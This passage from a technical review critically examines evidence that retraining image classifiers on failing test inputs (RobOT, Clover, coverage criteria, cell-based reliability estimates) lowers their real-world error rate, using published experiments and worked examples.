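Wang and colleagues tested RobOT on four datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They used LeNet-5, a small early network, for the first three and the deeper ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They added selected test inputs to the original training data and trained the existing model for 10 more passes through the enlarged set, or 40 for CIFAR-10. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 adversarial examples from FGSM and 10,000 from PGD, and reported an average robustness increase of 67.02%.

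Each experiment retrains a model only once, so none runs RobOT's full loop.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on the ordinary test sets before and after retraining them with 10% of the inputs that the two attacks produced.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.02% | 98.95% | 7 in 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.70% | 90.63% | 7 in 10,000 |
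| SVHN | 88.84% | 87.13% | 445 in 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.39% | 90.13% | 26 in 10,000 |

Seven extra errors in 10,000 could easily be due to chance, but the SVHN result probably isn't, since the retrained model made about 15% more mistakes than the original on ordinary photographs of house numbers. Wang, Wei and colleagues write that accuracy fell by no more than 1% in the RobOT experiments, but on SVHN it fell by 1.71 percentage points.

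These are the paper's only measurements on unaltered images, so they are its closest evidence on Claim 4, that retraining on failures lowers the error rate in use. All four results run slightly against the claim, but they don't refute it, because each test set came from the same source as the training data. For example, a model that got better at reading dim or blurred house numbers might show little improvement on SVHN's own test set.

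### FOL on more robust models

RobOT's selection rules rely on FOL, so Wang and colleagues first checked whether FOL is related to robustness. For each dataset, they compared the original model with two others, one retrained on 5% of the generated inputs and one on 10%. They attacked all three models and plotted the FOL of the resulting adversarial examples. The values clustered close to zero for the most robust model, spread further for the middle one, and spread furthest for the original. This order held for all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the stronger PGD attack also produced examples with much lower FOL than FGSM did.

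Wang and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but it comes from three models per dataset, and they made the robust ones by retraining on the same kinds of attack. FOL can be low because the loss is flat all around an image, which is real robustness, or because the model is so confident that its gradients no longer give an attack a useful direction. The plots don't show which explanation is correct. Using FOL this way also wouldn't save a developer any work, because it requires attacking every model first, and the developer could then just count the successful attacks.

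### FOL against DeepGini

The main comparison used the same pools of test inputs for FOL and DeepGini. One pool combined inputs from FGSM and PGD. The others came from the coverage-guided tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, the last of which uses a genetic algorithm to choose which neurons to target for each seed. Wang and colleagues selected 1% to 10% of each pool using BE-ST, KM-ST or DeepGini, and retrained a copy of the model on each selection.

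Robustness rose under every strategy, and rose further with more inputs. The two FOL strategies beat DeepGini in all cases but one. Their average advantage ranged from 30.48% to 84.62% depending on the pool, and was 50.65% overall according to the paper's summary. These percentages are relative to DeepGini's improvement, so if DeepGini raised robustness by 40 points, a 50% advantage would mean a rise of 60 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to FOL selecting inputs with higher and more varied losses, while DeepGini often chose inputs with low loss.

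Every copy received the same number of inputs, so this is a fair test of which rule chooses better from a given pool. But it lacks two controls that matter for Claim 4: a copy trained on a random selection from the pool, and a copy trained for the same extra time on ordinary images. Without the second, nobody can tell how much of an improvement comes from the failing inputs and how much from more training.

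### Tests from other tools

Wang and colleagues then used inputs from the three coverage-guided tools to test the models they had retrained on FGSM and PGD examples. The accuracies below are for the models retrained on BE-ST selections.

| Images | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.12% | 76.39% | 82.60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.57% | 38.15% | 50.55% |
| SVHN | 37.10% | 32.83% | 25.71% |
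| CIFAR-10 | 25.25% | 18.28% | 22.37% |

Averaged over the datasets and all three selection strategies, the retrained model's accuracy was 18.64 percentage points lower on DeepXplore's inputs than on the attack examples, 26.41 points lower on DLFuzz's and 23.09 points lower on ADAPT's. On CIFAR-10, the most varied of the four image sets, the retrained model still misclassified 74% to 82% of the inputs, depending on the tool.

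Some of the improvement carried over. These tools normally keep only inputs that make the original model fail. If they did so here, the original model's accuracy on those inputs would be zero, and 25% would be a real gain. FOL also kept its lead over DeepGini, which reached only 12.92%, 9.31% and 12.08% on CIFAR-10. But the result is a bad sign for transfer to real-world errors. FGSM, PGD and the three tools all use the network's gradients to compute small changes to images from the same datasets. A photo taken through a blurred lens, or one showing an unfamiliar style of house number, has much less in common with an FGSM example than DLFuzz's output does.

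Wang and colleagues concluded that retraining needs more diverse inputs than attack examples alone. The likely reason, given in their related-work discussion, is that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks used to generate its examples.

### FOL-Fuzz against ADAPT

For the last experiment, Wang and colleagues ran ADAPT and their own generator, FOL-Fuzz, for the same amount of time, retrained a model on all the test inputs each had produced, and measured the rise in robustness. The table gives the results after 20 minutes.

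| Images | Inputs from FOL-Fuzz | Rise in robustness | Inputs from ADAPT | Rise in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 68.02% | 8,943 | 54.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 69.03% | 21,872 | 27.24% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 39.99% | 33,692 | 34.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 27.36% | 6,947 | 20.54% |
| Average | 13,667 | 51.10% | 17,864 | 34.17% |

ADAPT found more failures on every dataset, but retraining on them helped less. Wang and colleagues noticed that ADAPT tended to produce many inputs around the same seed, which raised coverage without adding much for the model to learn from. The number of failures a method finds is therefore a bad guide to how much retraining on them will help.

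The average gap is 17 points, but it would be about 9 without Fashion-MNIST. The paper's attack settings for that dataset also look odd, because the listed size of one PGD step, 0.05, is larger than the entire FGSM change of 0.03. This may be a misprint. Wang, Wei and colleagues, who followed the RobOT paper and its code, used a step of 0.005.

### Old attacks on a new model

All of these robustness scores depend on which model the 20,000 validation attacks targeted. RobOT's definition of robustness requires new attacks on the retrained model, but the experiments seem to have used one stored set of attacks per dataset.

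The attacks were probably not rerun on the retrained models for the main results of either RobOT or QuoTe. Wang, Wei and colleagues, who adapted the released code for their own experiments, describe RobOT's validation examples as attacks on the original model. They also say that both RobOT and QuoTe used a combined set of attack examples to compare original models with their retrained versions. Wang and colleagues' guide to the code is less conclusive. It lists one script that generates adversarial inputs "for test selection and robustness evaluation", which is consistent with either rerunning the attacks or reusing the original examples.

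A two-pixel classifier shows how retraining can correct a failing input without improving robustness. Brightness is measured from mid-grey, so values can be negative, and the classifier outputs "yes" whenever the first pixel is above zero. The seed is $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the attack budget is 0.3. An attack lowers the first pixel to $-0.1$, and the classifier wrongly outputs "no". Retraining on $(-0.1, 0.2)$ with the label "yes" could produce a classifier that outputs "yes" whenever the second pixel is above zero instead. Accuracy on the stored example would rise from 0% to 100%, but a new attack on the seed could lower the second pixel to $-0.1$ and cause another error. Under RobOT's own definition, the classifier's robustness would remain zero after retraining.

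Real networks are unlikely to behave this badly. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so a stored set is still somewhat difficult. But how much of a 67% improvement would remain under fresh attacks is unknown. Wang and colleagues could have measured this, because they attacked each retrained model separately for the FOL plots, but they report no accuracy on those examples.

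A developer using RobOT's loop with a stored set of examples would have the same problem. If the required robustness is 80%, the loop stops once the model classifies 80% of those examples correctly, even if a new attack could easily fool it.

The attacks were also mild. PGD ran for only ten steps, while stronger evaluations use more steps and restart the search from several random points. The FGSM change on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels, while researchers often allow eight. Wang and colleagues also used the same two attacks, with the same settings, to make both the retraining inputs and the validation examples. The underlying images differed, so the models could not do well by memorising particular pictures, but they could still learn to handle the characteristic patterns of these two attacks. The large drop on inputs from other tools suggests that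 they partly did.

The overlap also complicates one of the paper's arguments against coverage. On the three simpler datasets, retraining on attack examples often improved robustness more than retraining on inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz or ADAPT, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that coverage-guided tests are of doubtful use. But the validation set consisted entirely of attack examples, which gave an advantage to the models retrained on that kind of input.

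In QuoTe, Chen and colleagues report improvements on a wider variety of network architectures. This makes the result more general, but it does not solve the problem that the validation set stays the same after retraining.

### Later comparisons with RobOT

The most detailed later test is in a 2024 paper by Wang, Wei and colleagues, who developed a rival method called Clover. Clover makes copies of a failing input with small random changes, then scores the input by the average probability that the model gives to the same wrong label on those copies. For example, if the model mistakes an altered image of a cat for a dog, and three copies get "dog" probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. A high score means that the model tends to make the same mistake on similar images, and Wang, Wei and colleagues expect retraining on such an input to correct many of those mistakes too.

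These experiments compared selection rules on four models, from LeNet-5 on SVHN to ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each rule selected test inputs from three pools, at seven sizes from 1,000 to 20,000, giving 84 retrained models per rule. Unlike the RobOT experiments, these included random selection.

| Rule compared with Clover's | Clover's advantage in robustness improvement |
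|---|---|
| Random selection | 11–18% |
| KM-ST | 12–18% |
| BE-ST | 17–39% |
| DeepGini | 40–45% |

KM-ST performed almost the same as random selection. BE-ST seems to have done somewhat worse than random, and DeepGini clearly did worse than random. RobOT's headline result in 2021 was FOL's large lead over DeepGini, but that lead means less if DeepGini is worse than random selection on pools of inputs that already fail, as it appears to be. Selecting inputs by FOL may have almost no benefit.

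Clover did better still when it generated its own inputs. With time budgets from half an hour to five hours, it improved robustness by 67–129% more than ADAPT and 48–100% more than RobOT. When Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced Clover's own score with FOL and kept the rest of the generator, it still beat RobOT, so some of the advantage came from how Clover searches. The gap in the number of failing inputs was widest on adversarially trained models, where Clover produced 9.2 times as many as RobOT.

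The scoring has the weakness described above. Wang, Wei and colleagues made 20,000 FGSM and PGD examples from each test set and used them to score both the original and the retrained models. They note the related problem that a retrained model will usually pass the tests it trained on, which gives developers "a false sense of robustness". To avoid this, they used different examples for scoring, but they did not rerun the attacks or add photographs from elsewhere.

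### Neuron coverage and robustness

Wang and colleagues abandoned neuron coverage because three earlier papers had found little link between it and robustness. One of them, *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, shares two authors with the RobOT paper. Wang, Wei and colleagues also cite earlier findings that some coverage criteria can be satisfied by almost any set of tests, that others need careful tuning before tests reach high coverage, and that retraining on coverage-guided tests has brought only small gains.

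One reply is that the early criteria measured coverage badly. Most of them cut a neuron's output into bands and count the bands that the tests reach, which throws away information about how outputs vary together. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which works on the continuous outputs. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances $\varsigma_{ij}$ between the outputs of every pair of neurons over the test set, including each neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance:

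$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The total is the sum over all layers. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Their first objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a single neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100 and the other pair is ignored. In the reverse order, all four tests count and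 the score ends at 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot express coverage as a percentage or use such a figure to decide when to stop. Because the total is a sum over layers, one layer with large outputs can dominate it. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects the shape of the data, but they concede that this would not solve the main problems.

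Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues decided which criterion was best. The 2023 study assumed that certain test sets should score higher than others and checked which criteria ranked them that way. For instance, a set of adversarial examples that fool the model was supposed to have higher coverage than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues answer that a set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the model's normal behavior. In ordinary software, too, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of passing tests.

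This seems right, and it also weakens the older complaint. If coverage measures how widely a set of tests ranges over a network's behaviour, it could do that well and still correlate poorly with robustness to FGSM. The low correlation does show that developers cannot expect retraining on high-coverage tests to make a model robust, as many of the tools were promoted as doing. Kim and colleagues praise the part of the 2023 study that used NLC to guide the generation of new inputs, and accept that the criterion could still be useful there. The argument over NLC does not settle how coverage relates to the goals of testing, which Guo and colleagues also found unresolved in 2025.

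### Fifteen metrics under five kinds of shift

In July 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published a much broader experiment, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, which compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label and retrain on. They used handwritten digits, road images from the online-course company Udacity for predicting steering angles, Android apps to be classified as malicious or harmless, and film reviews.

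They began by surveying 26 earlier papers on choosing test inputs. Of these, 23 used test data from the original source, 11 used adversarial examples and 8 used corrupted data, such as blurred images. Only 2 tested natural shifts, where unedited data comes from a different source, and none tested label shifts, where the mix of classes changes.

For each shift, Zhang and colleagues built a test set of half ordinary and half shifted inputs. They used each metric to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from the set, retrained the model on those, and measured the change in accuracy on the rest. For the natural shifts, the shifted inputs came from a second collection of handwritten characters, a second set of driving images, an older collection of Android malware and a set of customer reviews. For the temporal shifts, they were apps from 2018 and 2019, given to a model trained on apps from 2017.

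The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when inputs were selected using k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). KMNC divides each neuron's output range into sections and prioritises inputs that reach new ones. It had the best average retraining result on classification tasks.

| Data | No shift | Corrupted | Adversarial | Temporal | Natural | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
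| Digits | 0.81 | 3.09 | 37.42 | – | 5.57 | 0.72 |
| Steering | −1.91 | 0.17 | 32.32 | – | 1.19 | −1.90 |
| Android apps | 0.09 | – | 6.51 | 0.39 and 1.00 | 9.75 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | −1.34 | 6.59 | 8.72 | – | 0.39 | 5.40 |

Accuracy rose far more under adversarial shifts than under natural ones, but the models also started with far more errors there. The digit classifier started at 50.06% accuracy on the adversarial mixture and 92.76% on the natural one, and retraining removed about three quarters of its errors in both cases. For the Android apps, retraining removed around 15% of errors under the adversarial shift and 63% under the natural one. For the reviews, it removed only about 2% of errors under the natural shift, a smaller share than under the adversarial one.

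Retraining on a few natural inputs can therefore help a lot with more inputs of the same kind, which is useful to developers who can collect and label some data from real use. This result provides little evidence about RobOT, because the models tested on a natural shift had been trained on examples of that shift. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain a model on adversarial examples and then test it on the natural mixture.

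FOL is not among the 15 metrics. It would have been hard to include because Zhang and colleagues wanted to choose inputs before paying people to label them, and FOL needs the correct label and usually the seed. DeepGini, which was included, found many failures but was mediocre for retraining. Its average gain on the classification tasks was 3.59 points, compared with 4.37 for KMNC. KMNC's success is some evidence against the view that coverage is useless in retraining, although its lead was small. Over all 30 experimental settings, which include the steering tasks, KMNC averaged 4.29 points, compared with 4.04 for random selection and 4.46 for the best metric.

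Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was by far the best metric at finding failures on the classification tasks. It picks inputs whose internal activations are unusually far from those of the training data. On average, the model misclassified 105 of the 125 inputs DSA picked, but retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points. KMNC's selections contained only about 14 misclassified inputs, yet retraining on them gave the best result.

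DSA did poorly partly because of the Android experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues retrained on the selected apps alone. Nothing in the new training data preserved what the network had learned about ordinary apps, and accuracy on the 2019 mixture fell by 27.90 points. But DSA also did worse than random selection in experiments that kept the original training data. On ordinary film reviews, for example, random selection raised one classifier's accuracy by 0.85 points, while DSA lowered it by 2.45. On the natural mixture of digits, random selection raised accuracy by 5.97 points and DSA by 5.04. Random selection has an advantage because it resembles the inputs on which the model will be scored more closely than a selection made up almost entirely of failures does.

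Zhang and colleagues also tested whether retraining on some failures corrects others. They grouped failing inputs into clusters with similar features, retrained on 85% of one cluster, and tested the model on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. On average, retraining corrected 67–87% of the held-out failures in the same cluster, depending on the dataset, but only 16–32% of those in other clusters. They take this as evidence that each cluster represents a separate fault. The result is also consistent with the drop that Wang and colleagues saw when they moved from attack examples to DLFuzz's inputs. Even the lower range overstates the benefit of retraining, because the tests contain only inputs that the model originally got wrong. Accuracy on them starts at zero and cannot fall, and the tests leave out any inputs that retraining newly broke.

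Extra training also makes it harder to attribute gains to the new inputs. LeNet-1, an even smaller network than LeNet-5, gained between 3.39 and 4.12 points on ordinary digits whichever metric chose the inputs. Retraining added at most 200 images to a training set of 60,000, so the additional passes through the old data are a more likely cause than the new images.

### Where this leaves Claim 4

Settling Claim 4 would require comparing a model retrained on failures with a copy given equal extra training on other data, with both scored on inputs from real use. None of these experiments includes that comparison. The RobOT experiments are good evidence that retraining on failures protects a model against more failures of the same kind, at least when the attacks target the old weights. They show no benefit for ordinary images, and a loss for those in SVHN. DSA's results count against the simplest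 form of the claim, that more failures in the training data lead to fewer errors later. On this evidence, a developer with a limited labelling budget would do better to spend it on a random sample of inputs from real use than on the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

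## Theory linking nearby failing inputs to the error rate in use

Theory could make up for some of the missing evidence from real use if a failing test input close to a photograph implied something about λ, the error rate in use.

A single failing input implies nothing about λ by itself, because λ is the total probability of all inputs the model gets wrong, and one exact combination of 150,528 pixel values contributes practically zero. Two classifiers could both call the altered panda a gibbon, although one makes no other mistakes and the other misclassifies half of all pandas. To estimate λ from the failing input, a tester needs to know the size of the region of failing inputs around it and how often real inputs fall there. Geometry can help with the size, but how often inputs fall there depends on users and cameras, so studying the network alone cannot determine it.

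### Flat decision boundaries

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the best argument for a link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They compare the distance to the nearest failing input with the error rate in noise, $\mu$. To measure $\mu$, they add normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value of an image, and count how many of the noisy copies the network misclassifies.

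The decision boundary is the surface on which the network's answer changes. Suppose it is flat near the image, at an $L_2$ distance $d$. Noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can carry it across. That movement is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore

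$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

For example, if $\sigma = 0.1$, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a network misreads 1% of the noisy copies, then the boundary is about 0.23 from the original image, since $\Phi(-2.33) = 0.01$. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of values, which for a 224 by 224 colour image is $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$. The nearest failing input is about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

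Adversarial examples therefore need no special explanation, because any network with a roughly flat boundary and a 1% error rate in this noise must have them. A tester who finds the nearest failing input knows $d$ and can also use the formula to calculate $\mu$. If retraining doubled $d$ from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate in noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million. This relationship is the best theoretical reason to expect that retraining on failing inputs also reduces other errors (Claim 4).

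Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then used a PGD attack to search for the nearest failing input. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with failing inputs farther away than its error rate in noise implied. RobOT also retrains models on attacks, so the distance to the nearest failing input probably exaggerates how much this retraining improves a model's performance in noise.

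For one photograph of a panda, the formula is fairly accurate for one wrong label but may fail for another. At $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 at which an attack found one. But when the attack accepted any wrong label, it found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would misread 38% of the noisy pandas. Either the network does misread that many, or the indri region is so narrow that noise rarely hits it.

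### From noise to failing inputs, but not back

One result in the same paper needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network misreads a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, the median distance $m$ from a noisy copy to the nearest failing input satisfies

$$m \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

A flat boundary puts the failing inputs at this maximum distance, and any other shape puts them at least as close. Therefore, if a model makes errors on noisy inputs, there must be failing inputs nearby.

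Testers need the converse, that nearby failing inputs imply frequent errors under noise, but it is false. Failing inputs could form thin spikes that come close to every image but take up almost no volume. An attack would then succeed on every image, even though noise would almost never cause an error.

The theorem is more useful when there are no failing inputs nearby. Rearranged, it gives $\mu \le \Phi(-m/\sigma)$. If half of the noisy copies had no failing input within 0.3, the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ could not exceed 0.13%. However, an attack that finds no failing input within 0.3 does not prove that none exists there. A tester would need a proof for each noisy copy, and methods for producing such proofs do not scale well to large networks.

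### Where the argument fails

The formula gives the error rate under noise of a chosen strength, and that rate is not λ. With the boundary still at 0.23, lowering $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.02 (about five of the 255 brightness levels) reduces the error rate from 1% to less than one in $10^{30}$. The same failing input could therefore matter for very grainy photographs but not for clean ones.

Boundaries can also curve. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe how the boundary near a single image can look flat or highly curved in a two-dimensional slice through the input space, depending on the slice's directions. Ford and colleagues found a clear exception to their argument in a digit classifier. Adversarial training had made it more robust to small changes but no better on noisy inputs, and they attribute this to a boundary that is far from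 flat.

The most important limit is that many changes in real images don't resemble noise. Ford and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, including blur, fog and low contrast. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved the average score. But at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was only 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. Training an ImageNet model on noisy images raised its accuracy in noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

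Saving an image to a file can change whether a model classifies it correctly. The ImageNet model trained on noise was 57% accurate on the noisiest images when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published versions, which are compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary picture file had the opposite effect and corrected the error.

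Measuring accuracy in noise is an easy way to check robustness scores. Ford and colleagues did this for several published defences against adversarial examples. Other researchers had already shown that these defences were ineffective because they only hid the gradients that attacks follow. None of the defences improved accuracy in noise. Testing RobOT's retrained models in the same way would help show whether their low FOL values reflect real robustness or uninformative gradients.

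### Two cells

A tester who wants λ itself has to bring in the operational profile. The simplest way is to split the possible inputs into regions, or cells. If $Op_i$ is the share of use that falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within it, then

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose cell A receives 99.9% of inputs and the model misclassifies 0.1% of them, while cell B receives the remaining 0.1% and the model misclassifies half of them.

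| Cell | Share of use | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.000999 |
| B | 0.1% | 50% | 0.000500 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.001499 |

λ is about 0.0015, or three errors in every 2,000 inputs. A tool that ran 1,000 tests in each cell would find about 500 failures in B and one in A, and its developers would naturally work on B. Repairing B completely would remove a third of the errors in use. This is well worth doing, but much less than a failure count of 500 to one suggests.

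The gain would also disappear if retraining on B's failures raised the error rate in A from 0.1% to 0.15%. The test sets in the RobOT experiments were far too small to detect a change of 0.05 percentage points. The loss on SVHN was 34 times as large as that.

As in the earlier zoo example, λ also depends on the shares. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, accuracy for that user would be 87.3%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 58.8%. These mixtures are hypothetical, since nobody measured what the users asked.

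### The cell-based reliability model

Zhao and colleagues turned this sum into a method for estimating λ from robustness tests. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), a team that includes most of the same people, give a longer version in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. The method has four steps.

1. Split the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
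2. Estimate each cell's share of use from a dataset. The method places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. Find each cell's correct label, draw random inputs from the cell, and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its error rate and add up the products.

Step 3 is a robustness test, but it measures how many of a seed's neighbours fail instead of checking whether any do. It also compares the model's output with the correct label, so the classifier that calls everything "dog" would fail it.

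The shares and error rates are only estimates, so each has a variance, written $\mathbb{V}$. Dong and colleagues combine the variances into one for λ and calculate an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

$\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$ is the estimate from step 4, and $z$ is 1.96 for a confidence level of 97.5%.

The method rests on six assumptions.

1. Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the dataset is good enough to estimate it.
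2. The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell share one correct label.
4. In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often violate the second assumption by balancing their datasets. They note that developers could instead estimate the shares from an unlabelled sample from real use, which would avoid the work of labelling. The fourth assumption is needed for cells that contain no recorded input. The method labels such a cell by a majority vote of the model's own predictions.

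### r-separation

The first and third assumptions come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020). They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For four image datasets, they measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes and compared it with common perturbation budgets.

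| Images | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images because they were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy. Yang and colleagues removed a few ImageNet images for the same reasons.

They also proved that on r-separated data, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An input less than $r$ from a real cat is more than $r$ from every real dog, so the classifier calls it a cat. With a budget below $r$, no altered image from such data needs two conflicting labels. RobOT's budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits is below $r$, which is half of 0.737, or about 0.37. The proof doesn't show that a person would still recognise the altered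 digit.

On the three smaller datasets, $r$ is about 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual budget. Zhao and colleagues state that it is typically three to seven times the budget, but that is roughly the ratio for $2r$. The error does not affect the later experiments on images, which use the correct values of $r$.

The larger problem is that Yang and colleagues measured datasets, not everything a camera might record. They acknowledge this and expect very close images from different classes to be rare. But adding images can shrink the smallest distance between classes and can never increase it. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, a 2021 paper, examined 13 datasets and found that five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. The assumption that every real classification problem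 has a safe minimum distance is therefore too strong.

### The 250 by 250 example

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square with sides of length 1. They estimated $r$ at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They also tried two other synthetic datasets, one with sparse points and one with dense points.

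| Dataset | Error rate on the test set | Estimate of λ | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The estimates are below the test error in all three cases, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues say this is because the networks are robust and the method finds a middle point between robustness and test error. But if the test set is a random sample from the operational profile, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of λ. An upper bound of 0.49% when the test error is 1.80% therefore suggests that the bound is wrong, unless the test set was very small.

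The majority vote is a likely cause. In a cell with no data, the method treats the model's majority prediction as the correct label, so if the model misclassifies every point there, the method records an error rate of zero. Sparse data leaves more of these empty cells.

The bound is also too tight. The published figure for the Siemens example follows only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the formula gives a bound of about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error. The formula also assumes that errors in the 62,500 cells are independent, which tightens the bound further by letting them cancel out. The errors are not independent, because each recorded point's bump is 0.2, or 50 cells, wide, so one unrepresentative point distorts the estimated shares of thousands of cells together.

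### Images and the scaling problem

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image had only two intervals, light and dark, there would be $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most heavily used cells, until they cover perhaps 99% of use, and assuming the worst about the rest. That would be safe but would add one percentage point to the estimate of λ.

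For their image experiments, they used an autoencoder, a network that can compress an image and reconstruct it, to reduce each digit to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed space but ran the robustness tests on full-size images. The longer version uses the same approach but samples regions around images from the dataset instead of ranking cells.

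| Model | Error rate on the test set | λ, first version | λ, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

The two versions give results that differ by a factor of 77 for what appears to be the same digit classifier. The method's results depend too much on procedure to support a claim about λ yet.

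Part of the difference probably comes from counting the operational profile twice. The longer version picks images at random from the dataset, so common kinds of image already appear more often. It then weights each image by its estimated share of use, $w_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This objection follows from the formula itself, not from a published critique. In the two-cell example, 99,900 of 100,000 recorded inputs would come from A, and each would also get 999 times the weight of an input from B. The formula would return 0.0010, as if cell B did not exist, while a plain average over the sampled inputs would give the correct value of 0.0015. Dong and colleagues also calculated the plain average. For the ordinary digit classifier, it was above the test error of 2.35%, which made it at least 50 times their weighted estimate.

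The CIFAR-10 results bear on Claim 4. Adversarial training reduced the estimate of λ by about two thirds, yet nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered test images. Which result matters depends on what users submit. The estimate describes images in which every pixel value is randomly shifted by up to 0.1, or 25 brightness levels, because the method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each region. If users submit ordinary photographs, the test error is the better guide and adversarial training made the model worse. The adversarially trained model's estimate of 9.7% is also suspiciously low, because its error rate on unaltered test images was 16.3% and adding noise should not reduce it. The sampled regions probably included many training images, on which this model's error rate was only 0.13%.

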